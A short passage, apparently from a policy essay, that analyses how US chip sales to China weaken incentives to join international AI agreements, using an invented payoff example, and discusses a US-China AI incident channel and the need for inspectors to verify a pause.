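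Just before the December summit, President Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China. Such sales make staying out of an agreement more attractive to every country that has not joined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to chips raises a country's payoff by 5 and that joining a binding agreement otherwise lowers it by 2. If only members can buy chips, the country gains 3 by joining. If outsiders can buy chips worth 4, joining adds only 1 in chip access, so the country loses 1 overall by joining.

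A hub that wants to reward restraint with compute must refuse sales that its own companies want to make, and its partners must believe it will keep refusing. The American record gives them little reason to believe this. A country that expects to be able to buy chips anyway can delay joining, even if the hub announces that only members will get them.

Sales to China matter most, because both proposed treaties need its signature and because more Chinese compute shortens the response window in Gan's model. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue talks, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help clear up a false alarm before either side restarts a race. Gan's model leaves out this danger because it assumes that every finding is true. The channel would not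 expose a secret program, so a pause would still need inspectors.
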